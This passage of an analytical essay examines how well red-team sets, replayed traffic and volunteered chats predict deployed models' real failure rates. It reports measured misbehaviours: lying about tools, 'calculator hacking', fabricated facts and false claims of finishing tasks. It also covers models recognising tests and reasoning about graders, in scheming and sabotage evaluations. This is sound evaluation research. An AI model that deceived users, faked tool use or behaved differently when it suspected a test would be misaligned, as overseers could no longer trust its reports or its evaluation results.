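| An embedding | Only if it captures the details that make the model fail | Depends on how many of its numbers the analyst keeps |
| The full input | Yes, for fresh runs in the same conditions | Almost never |

Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about, but many of the failures red-teamers elicit depend on wording. In the prompt families in *Humanity's First Exam*, models usually failed on one of four nearly identical prompts. An embedding would presumably put all four close together, so reweighting based on embeddings might not separate the prompt that fails from the other three.

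A better description would keep whatever predicts failure and drop the rest. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) takes this approach by learning a representation that keeps enough of the text to account for confounding but drops enough to restore overlap. Zhang and Cai select a small subset of the words, then check whether the prediction errors for treatment and for outcome are still related. If they are, the selected words have missed something, but the check can't show that the words are adequate.

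Neither method transfers easily to evaluation sets. Both were designed for studies that record outcomes in both groups they compare, but here the traffic has no grades. The analyst can learn which features predict failure within the evaluation set, but she will miss any feature that hardly varies there. For example, if nearly every prompt in the set is adversarial, she can learn almost nothing from the grades about how much adversarial phrasing affects failure.

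### Trials of embedding-based weights

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* tests reweighting on two collections of coding prompts, one of 1,140 and one of 992, for which the true scores were known. For each of four CodeLlama models, it predicts the average score on each collection by reweighting the model's scores on the other. The method describes each prompt with a 768-number embedding and caps weights above the 90th percentile. The eight predictions of CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference solution, were off by an average of 1.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Errors were about 2 points for the share of programs that passed their tests, which the study measured for only one model. When each collection was cut to 100 prompts, the largest error was 17 points.

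These errors are small, but the paper doesn't report how large they would have been without weighting. For every model, the errors it reports for ordinary linear regression are equal and opposite in the two directions, as they would be if the regression just predicted the average of the first collection. If so, the unweighted error was only about 1.7 points. Four other settings for the cap gave average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points, worse than not weighting, and the paper chose its setting by comparing errors on these same collections. The weighting therefore brought at best a modest gain on two collections that were already much alike, neither of which came from people trying to break CodeLlama.

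The result of reweighting can depend on how much the original and target prompts overlap. In *Fisher Random Walk*, Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025) compared five language models on 100 questions from each of several topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with GPT-4 judging which model gave the better answer. They reweighted the clinical-knowledge questions to resemble other topics, after compressing a 256-number embedding to six numbers. Reweighting towards college medicine produced nearly the same pattern of significant differences between models as the real college-medicine questions, but reweighting towards medical genetics did not closely match the pattern from the real genetics questions.

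A plot of the embeddings had suggested this, since the clinical and college-medicine questions occupied much the same region and the genetics questions did not. That is encouraging for using such plots as a warning sign, but it is only two cases. The study also compares patterns of statistical significance, so it doesn't estimate how far off a failure rate would be.

### A healthy effective sample size

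A high effective sample size doesn't show that the weights are right. In the chatbot example, the worse estimate had the higher effective sample size. When the analyst weighted by topic alone, her estimate was far too high, with an effective sample size of about 208. Adding phrasing made the estimate right on average but reduced the effective sample size to 104. The effective sample size had been higher without phrasing because leaving out that feature made the weights more even. Checking that the weighted prompts matched traffic on every recorded feature wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, since topic matched perfectly.

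Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar problem in an experiment on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They reweighted replies instead of prompts, using one model's existing replies to estimate how good a second model's replies would be. Each weight was the reply's probability under the second model divided by its probability under the first.

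For three new configurations that differed meaningfully from the old model, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual number of replies. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised it to between 82% and 95%. The smoothed weights still identified the better of two configurations only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, although the researchers had expected smoothing to make the method work. Generating new replies and grading them with a calibrated automatic judge identified the better configuration 94% of the time.

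They blame missing replies and unreliable probabilities. The old model rarely wrote the kinds of reply typical of the new ones, and no smoothing can supply them. For a copy of the old model, every weight should have been equal, but the raw effective sample size was 26% instead of 100%. The experiment therefore can't show how weighting would have performed with accurate probabilities.

Their explanation of the coverage problem includes a formula that applies to prompts too. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the target and $\beta$ of the source, then a correctly weighted estimate from $n$ cases has a standard error of at least

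$$\frac{\sigma\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome within the group. For ordinary plain prompts in the chatbot example, $\alpha = 0.979$, $\beta = 0.1$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. The bound is about 98 per 100,000, nearly the whole of the 98.5 calculated earlier for the full estimate. It identifies the group that needs more prompts, which a single effective sample size does not.

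### Selection on correct answers

In most AI studies of weighting, nobody knows the right answer for a set selected by outcome. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, built an experiment in which they did know it. When studying whether a model's written reasoning really produces its answers, some researchers analyse only the problems that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan wanted to know how much this filter changes the result.

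Pan and Pan generated 1,000 arithmetic problems, each a network of simple operations in which later steps use earlier results. The model GLM-5.3 solved each problem as written and, in a separate run, an edited version with one intermediate value replaced. A program computed the correct answer to both versions, so the researchers could record whether the model followed the edit on every problem, including those it had originally got wrong.

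GLM-5.3 followed the edit on 507 of the 1,000 problems, or 50.7%. It had answered 515 of the originals correctly, and it followed the edit on 299 of those, or 58.1%. The filter raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points. The covariance formula from the previous section gives exactly this gap.

Pan and Pan then tried to undo the filter's effect with inverse propensity weighting. The only feature they used was the number of operations in the problem that they could have edited. The table shows how often GLM-5.3 followed the edit.

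| Editable operations | Problems | Originals answered correctly | Followed the edit, all problems | Followed the edit, correct originals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% |

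Problems with more operations were less likely to pass the filter, so the weighting gave them more influence. Using a logistic regression to estimate the chance of passing lowered the estimate from 58.1% to 56.4%, removing 23% of the bias. Using the actual pass rate for each number of operations instead lowered it to 55.5%, removing 34%. About two-thirds of the bias remained even though the second method assumed nothing about the shape of the relationship.

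The usual diagnostics did not reveal this. In the logistic version, the effective sample size was 472 out of 515, and the largest weight was only 3.83. Overlap was good, with at least 31 correctly answered problems in every row of the table. The error came from differences within rows, which weighting by the number of operations can't correct. Among problems with seven operations, for instance, GLM-5.3 followed the edit 40.5% of the time if it had solved the original and 32.0% of the time overall.

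A fuller description might have done better. Pan and Pan weighted only on the number of operations, a crude measure of difficulty, as the uneven rates in the table suggest. But the fullest description, the exact text of each problem, would also have failed. Pan and Pan ran GLM-5.3 at a temperature of zero, where its answer to a given text is almost entirely fixed. The problems it got wrong therefore had practically no chance of passing the filter, and no weighting of the selected problems can make up for their absence.

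The size of the gap is specific to this experiment. Three other models also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though only the largest was statistically significant by itself. All the problems were arithmetic. The filter was also mild, since it let through about half the problems and selected on the answer to a related question. Staff who keep only the prompts that made a model fail select far more aggressively, and on the outcome they want to measure.

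### Errors in the recorded features

The number of operations in a generated problem is known exactly, but most features of a prompt, such as whether its phrasing is adversarial, depend on someone's judgement. Mistakes in those judgements can bias a weighted estimate even when the analyst has chosen the right features.

This problem was central to a dispute about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. To make the new photographs as easy to classify as the old ones, they matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agreed that a photograph showed the object named in its label. Image classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, so they seemed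 to have learned the peculiarities of the old one.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that the matching was flawed. Only a handful of workers had judged each photograph, so a mediocre one could score well by luck. The pool of new candidates contained more mediocre photographs than the old set did, so more of its high scores were lucky. So when an old and a new photograph had the same measured frequency, the new one tended to be harder. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for this error, they could explain all but about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

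The same thing happens when a kind of prompt that is rare in traffic is common in the test. Suppose the chatbot analyst uses an automatic labeller that catches every adversarial message but also mislabels 1% of plain ones. In traffic, it marks about 107,700 ordinary messages as adversarial, and 9,800 of them are. In the evaluation set, it marks about 101 ordinary prompts as adversarial, and 100 of them are. The adversarial label is therefore right 99% of the time in the test and 9% of the time in traffic, even though the labeller is the same.

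The analyst then applies the failure rate of real attacks to nearly 98,000 harmless messages. Her overall estimate is about 64 failures per 100,000 instead of 41, which is 56% too high. She could find the error by having people check a few hundred of the traffic messages that the labeller marked as adversarial, then use the corrected counts to set the weights. They would have to read real messages carefully, but nobody would have to run the model on them or grade a reply.

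## How well have different kinds of prompt predicted real failure rates?

Nobody seems to have weighted a red-team set to match traffic and then checked the estimated failure rate against the rate in real use. The nearest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who forecast how often new OpenAI models would fail after release and then counted the actual failures. They tried three sources of prompts, all written by ordinary users: a uniform sample of recent ChatGPT traffic; OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which staff had kept because earlier models failed on them; and WildChat, whose users shared their transcripts but weren't trying to make a model fail.

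### Forecasts from replayed conversations

For recent traffic they used deployment simulation, which replays a sample of past user conversations with a new model and grades its next response. To forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates, they cut off each sampled GPT-5.2 conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automatic grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The forecast for each failure was the share of replies that had it. No weights were needed, because the sample already had the same mix of prompts as recent traffic.

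After release, the same grader labelled about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The rest of the study's 1.3 million conversations were samples of about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team used these samples to make similar forecasts in hindsight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The team finished its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real failure rates. It registered a first set on 6 March, improved the replay software after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April. The team first looked at the real failure rates the next day.

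OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, reports the failure rates that OpenAI predicted by replay before releasing the model. Across the 11 kinds of disallowed content, these predictions were off by a median factor of about 1.9, compared with about 1.55 for the April forecasts. For sexual content, the March estimate was 47 failures per 100,000 replies, the April forecast was 92, and the real rate was 110. Real rates were higher than the March estimates in 10 of the 11 categories, although OpenAI had expected them to be lower because other safeguards also act on what users see.

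### Will a failure become more or less common?

Before a release, a developer most needs to know which failures will become more common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and Challenging Prompts predicted this for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, which gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

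| Changes whose direction each source predicted correctly | Replayed recent traffic | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Large changes, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, leaving out extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The last two rows, calculated from the study's published figures, show how much of the gap comes from one category. None of the four models failed on any extremism prompt, so Challenging Prompts predicted "no change" three times and was marked wrong each time. That is a real weakness, since a test that no longer produces failures can't detect changes in how often models fail. But the real extremism rates were also tiny. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in its sample.

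If extremism is excluded, replay's lead on large changes rests on two cases, both about help with violent crime. Across changes of all sizes, the two sources predict about equally well, though many of the smaller changes are probably noise. For example, the real rate for self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so both sources' predictions of a rise counted as wrong.

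### Test rates and real rates

Challenging Prompts are the closest thing in the study to a red-team set, so the table compares their failure rates for GPT-5.4 with the real ones. The ratio is the test rate divided by the real rate. "Violence" means graphic depictions of injury, and "violent wrongdoing" means help with violent crime.

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Real failures per 100,000 replies | Ratio | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from replay |
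|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
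| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

For hate, a developer could not have measured the ratio once and divided every later test score by it, because the ratio changed from model to model. If it had stayed the same, even a large ratio would have done no harm.

| Model | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Real failures per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,026 |
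| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 produced hateful content about equally often in real use, but GPT-5.1 failed the test nearly three times as often. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the test failure rate halved while the real rate more than tripled. A developer who had measured the ratio of real to test failure rates on GPT-5 and applied it to GPT-5.4's test score would have predicted about 6 failures per 100,000, a seventh of the true figure.

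Part of the fall in the ratio may come from how staff chose the prompts. Prompts chosen because a model failed on them will make that model look worse than later models whose failures weren't used in the selection. A developer may also train new models to avoid the failures it has collected. Neither explanation fits the violence category, though, where the four ratios were fairly steady at about 1,180, 1,280, 800 and 1,230.

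Because the ratio for hate changes, no single fixed number can correct the test rate. Nobody tried weighting the prompts individually, so the changing ratio does not show that this would fail. The ratio can change even when the weights are perfect. In the chatbot example from earlier sections, the raw test rate was about 317 times the true rate. Suppose a new version fails half as often on sensitive adversarial prompts and as often as before on everything else. The test rate falls from 13.1% to 6.7%, the true rate falls from 41 to 31 per 100,000, and the ratio drops to 214. The four weights still give the true rate on average, because failure rates within each kind of prompt match those in traffic.

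The size of the ratio also can't be used to measure selection within a topic. Suppose one user message in a hundred touched on subjects that could lead to hateful content, and the model never produced any elsewhere. Weighting by topic alone would turn the test rate of 5.7% into 57 per 100,000, not far from the real 39. If it were one message in a thousand, the same calculation would give 5.7 per 100,000, which is far too low. An analyst would need the topic's share of traffic to tell how much of the factor of 146 comes from an excess of hateful topics, which weights can correct. Any remaining gap would come from other differences, including the staff's preference for prompts that cause failures.

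Some of the movement comes from changes in the test scores themselves. OpenAI reported in March that GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the hate prompts. Seven weeks later, its card for GPT-5.5 put GPT-5.2's figure at 7.3%, noting that scores for older models come from their latest versions and that the evaluations vary somewhat. With the later figure, GPT-5.2's ratio would be 410 instead of 118. Challenging Prompts would also have been wrong about two of the seven large changes it got right, because the April test failure rates for hate and for sexual content involving minors fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, while the real rates rose.

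Grading can also be wrong. GPT-5.5 was graded as failing 13.2% of the hate prompts, but OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the score, and translating such text does not break OpenAI's rules.

### A fitted line instead of weights

To turn Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the three earlier models. With $t$ for the failure rate on the test and $q$ for the real rate, the line is

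$$\log q = \alpha \log t + \beta .$$

A slope $\alpha$ of 1 would mean a constant ratio between the two rates, while a slope of 0 would mean that the test score does not help predict the real rate. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, they replaced each observed rate $K/N$ with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, which adds half a failure and half a success.

The line has two unknowns and is fitted to only three points. Refitting it to the rounded published figures gives slopes from about −0.96 to 0.80 in the eight categories other than extremism. For hate, the slope is 0.16, so halving the test failure rate lowers the forecast by only about 10%. The forecast for GPT-5.4, 18.6 per 100,000, is close to the average of the earlier real rates and depends little on GPT-5.4's own score.

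For sexual content, the slope is −0.96. Among the three earlier models, those that did worse on the test did better in real use, so GPT-5.4's poor score produced a low forecast of 53.9, when the real rate was 110.2. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative. For non-violent wrongdoing it is 0.80, the closest to a constant ratio, but GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of these prompts. Its forecast therefore meant extrapolating the line far below the earlier data, which gave 0.7, a sixteenth of the real rate.

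Replay's forecasts were closer than the line's in six of the nine categories, and the line's were closer for harassment, self-harm and violence. The comparison tests only one crude way to use Challenging Prompts, and some of the line's misses come from basing it on only three earlier models. A developer with records from 20 releases might get better forecasts from the same prompts.

### WildChat and volunteered conversations

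The team replayed the last turn of 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used the failure rates as forecasts without correcting for who had shared the conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. Given two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that failed less in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

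Sheahan and Carroll ran a larger version with five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also checked whether WildChat could reveal a failure that was new when GPT-5.1 appeared. In this failure, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", the model used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as though it had run a search. WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 triggered this behaviour in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did.

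WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. These include lying about tools, claiming to have finished a task, and calculator hacking in general. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all misalignment categories, most of which are agentic. They must have averaged the two figures differently, and a few extreme misses may account for the 37. It still makes sense that WildChat did worse on agentic categories, since its conversations are mostly short chats from before such tools were common.

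Outside researchers are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader spot dishonesty. In the main study, the average WildChat error for misalignment was 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader and 2.5 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Volunteering compared with choosing for failure

WildChat's raw rates were usually within a factor of three of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the raw rates on Challenging Prompts were 61 to 1,230 times too high wherever the model failed at all. Ordinary users wrote the prompts in both collections, so this suggests that choosing prompts for failure distorts a rate far more than relying on volunteers does, even when the volunteers' chats are two or three years old. This agrees with the covariance formula for selection bias, since WildChat's users had no reason to favour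 messages on which GPT-5.4 would later fail.

Several other differences could contribute to the contrast. Staff collected Challenging Prompts by category, so hateful or sexual conversations make up a far larger share of the set than of real traffic. An analyst could correct at least that excess with topic labels. WildChat kept roughly the natural mix of topics. Forecasts from WildChat also cover all the tracked categories, including dishonesty, while Challenging Prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. Finally, WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so their chats may be a better guide to ChatGPT than to other companies' products.

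WildChat's advantage is also much clearer for estimating the size of a failure rate than for comparing models. Results on WildChat prompts identified the better model 63.9% of the time. Results on Challenging Prompts matched the true direction in 16 of 27 cases (59%), or in 67% of cases with extremism excluded. The two sets of figures cover different categories and pairs of models, so they don't show that either source is better for ranking models.

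Other evidence suggests that deliberately difficult prompts can rank models well. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged which replies were misaligned. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. However, Sheahan and Carroll didn't check either ranking against real use, and they suspect that everyday faults, such as inventing facts, may drive both.

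### The forecast that nothing will change

The team also compared replay with a baseline forecast that needs no new prompts, which is that the new model will fail as often as the previous one. Their first registered hypothesis was that replay would do better, but the results did not support it.

They scored each forecast by how much probability it gave to the number of failures that later occurred. If $K$ of $N$ real replies fail and the forecast rate is $p$, the loss per reply is

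$$-\frac{1}{N}\left\{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right\},$$

and a lower loss is better. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher ($p = 0.66$ in a one-sided test). Over the 11 kinds of disallowed content the two methods nearly tied, so the overall result depended on a few common forms of dishonesty. Replay predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000, and it rose to 207. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, and they rose to 322.

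The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. GPT-5.2's rate was 11 per 100,000. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have given an estimate about three times too low.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those categories favors replay, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all of them. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories they will be. The fairer argument for replay is that a no-change forecast can never predict a jump like the one in lying about tools.

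The study's headline result is a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is running, and any forecast that reflects these differences will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

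After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its registered figures. One was in the calculation that turned Challenging Prompts scores into rates. The other was a copying error, which put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made replay look better. After the corrections, replay beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$), down from eight ($p = 0.006$). Williams and colleagues say that readers should not treat the corrected result as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

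### When the test environment differs from the product

Nobody chose the replayed prompts to elicit failures, so replay's large errors must have another cause. Users may have written different things to GPT-5.4 than they had to GPT-5.2, or the test environment may have changed how the model replied, which would violate outcome stability.

The team isolated the environment's effect by having GPT-5.4 regenerate its own real replies. Comparing these with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of the change in prompts.

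With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error on calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so differences in the environment must account for a factor of at least eight there. That is plausible, because calculator hacking consists of misusing a browser tool. The team suspects the main cause was a replay system that generated replies differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed the problem.

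In some categories the two kinds of error had opposite signs and partly cancelled, so a forecast close to the real rate doesn't prove that the test environment was realistic.

Even a perfectly weighted red-team set run in that environment would only match the failure rate of the replayed traffic, so it would still underestimate the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight.

Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because a reply may depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, when a judge compared the real and simulated endings of a session, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of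 the time. They then gave the simulating model the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions this way, its rates of misconduct were also close to the real ones.

Even so, in April OpenAI described its replay system for ordinary ChatGPT traffic as "still experimental" and warned that the system's estimates sometimes had significant biases.

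### Models that recognise a test

Outcome stability can also fail because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

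| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

"Scheming" here covers deception and sabotage, and "reward hacking" means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. The model identified nearly every transcript from a conventional test as a test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

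Some of these averages combine very different results. The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the figure was 43.7%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

The team did not check Challenging Prompts for evaluation awareness. These prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that the tests it draws from production traffic don't have this problem. If so, evaluation awareness probably does not explain why Challenging Prompts predicted real failure rates poorly.

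Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeats that work with newer models. Both studies report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for agentic transcripts. The 12 models in the newer study scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of three companies, the newest scored highest.

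Li and colleagues also found that these scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. Every model they tried judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. The effect remained even when they regenerated the last nine messages with another model. This problem does not affect the close match between 5.38% and 5.12%, because GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in both sets. But forecasting a new model's failure rate requires having that model continue conversations that an older model began, and the match provides little evidence about that case.

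A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same warning about Beam, a language model whose reasoning mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was the jailbreak test, which is the closest to red-team material. The model sometimes remarked in that test that the user was attempting a jailbreak, and the report suggests that this may even help it resist.

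When a model recognizes a test, the effect on a weighted estimate depends on what gave the test away. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A jailbreak that makes the model suspicious in a test would make it just as suspicious if a user sent it, so outcome stability could still hold. But weak exchangeability fails when that obvious jailbreak stands in for subtler ones that share its recorded features but would not make the model suspicious. Describing the prompts better might fix this. No weighting of the prompts can remove the effect of a fake file system or a missing tool, because these flaws are present only in the test.

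Newer models may recognize even replayed traffic as a test. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with two models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI gives the comparison with the original sessions limited weight because several models had produced them, and it notes that rates of metagaming were almost identical in replay and real use. On the tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks.

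Apollo Research ran tests on Astra designed to bring out deception and sabotage. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it believes its actions have no real consequences, so analysts can't assume that awareness always makes a test score look too good.

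## How large can the remaining error be?

An analyst can weight a red-team set by every recorded feature and still be wrong by an unknown amount, because without grades for traffic she cannot test whether selection was ignorable. Hammon and Zinn (2025), in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*, conclude that the only option is a sensitivity analysis, since no test can tell ignorable from non-ignorable selection. In a sensitivity analysis, she calculates the answer under a range of assumptions about how selection worked.

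Some checks can still expose a bad set of weights. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* discusses Wu's suggestion to treat a recorded feature as if it were the outcome. In the chatbot example, the analyst could weight by topic alone and then estimate the share of messages that are adversarial. Her estimate would be 50.6%, compared with about 0.2% in the reference sample, so she would know that weighting by topic is not enough. But this check works only because somebody recorded the phrasing, and it cannot test cues that nobody recorded. The same commentary cites a 2018 study of online opt-in surveys by Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, in which the best adjustment removed only about 30% of the original bias despite rich background data.

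### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average. As before, let $\delta_i$ be 1 if message $i$ is in the evaluation set and 0 if it is not, and let $f = n/N$ be the share of traffic in the set. The test's failure rate is the traffic-wide average of $\delta_i y_i$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true rate $\mu$ gives

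$$\bar y_E - \mu = \frac{\overline{\delta y} - f\mu}{f} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\delta, y)}{f},$$

where the bar and the covariance run over all $N$ messages. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $\delta$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\bar y_E - \mu = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_y .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being selected and failing, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the messages were chosen.

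In the chatbot example, sampling 1,000 prompts from 10 million messages makes the square root about 100, and a failure rate of 41 per 100,000 makes $\sigma_y$ about 0.0203. A correlation of 0.064 is then enough to turn a true rate of 41 per 100,000 into an estimate of 13.1%. With 100 million messages and the same failure rate, a correlation of 0.020 would be enough.

The usual standards for judging correlations don't apply here, even though most researchers would dismiss correlations of that size. If all 1,000 prompts had failed, the correlation would still have been only 0.49 with 10 million messages, or 0.16 with 100 million. The correlation would have to stay under 0.0002 to keep the error below the true rate. The raw test rate has a larger expected squared error than an estimate from one randomly chosen message, because that message would nearly always be a success and give an estimated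 failure rate of zero.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Meng used a large online survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

For a weighted average, the formula uses the correlation between the outcome and $\delta_i w_i$, and the square root becomes $\sqrt{(1-f+\mathrm{CV}^2)/f}$, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. Weighting the chatbot set by topic cuts the correlation from 0.064 to 0.0028, a factor of about 23. But the uneven weights more than double the square root, so the error shrinks only about tenfold, from 13 percentage points to 1.3.

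The analyst can't use the formula to calculate and subtract her own error, because every message she has graded has $\delta = 1$, so her data contain no direct information about $\rho$. Meng proposes borrowing a plausible range for $\rho$ from similar studies whose errors later became known, as happens with polls after an election. A developer could do the same with models it has already released, but this history can be unstable. For hateful content in OpenAI's models, for example, the ratio of the test rate to the real rate shifted.

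The correlation also depends on the amount of traffic. In the chatbot example, it fell from 0.064 to 0.020 when traffic grew tenfold, even though the red-teamers and their prompts stayed the same. A correlation measured on a small product therefore can't be applied to a large one without adjusting for $f$.

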